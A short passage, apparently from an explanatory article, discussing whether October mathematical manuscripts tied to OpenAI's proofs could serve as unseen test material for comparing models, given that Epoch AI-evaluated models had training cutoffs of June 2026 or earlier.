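For a while, the October manuscripts could serve as unfamiliar material for comparing a model that reads them with a copy trained on them. As of 29 October, the published training cutoffs of the models Epoch AI had evaluated were all June 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI's October proofs. Mathematicians would first have to find a manuscript with a new idea that they understood well enough to write problems about. Testing a later model whose ordinary training included the manuscripts would be easier, but any improvement might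 come from the rest of its training.
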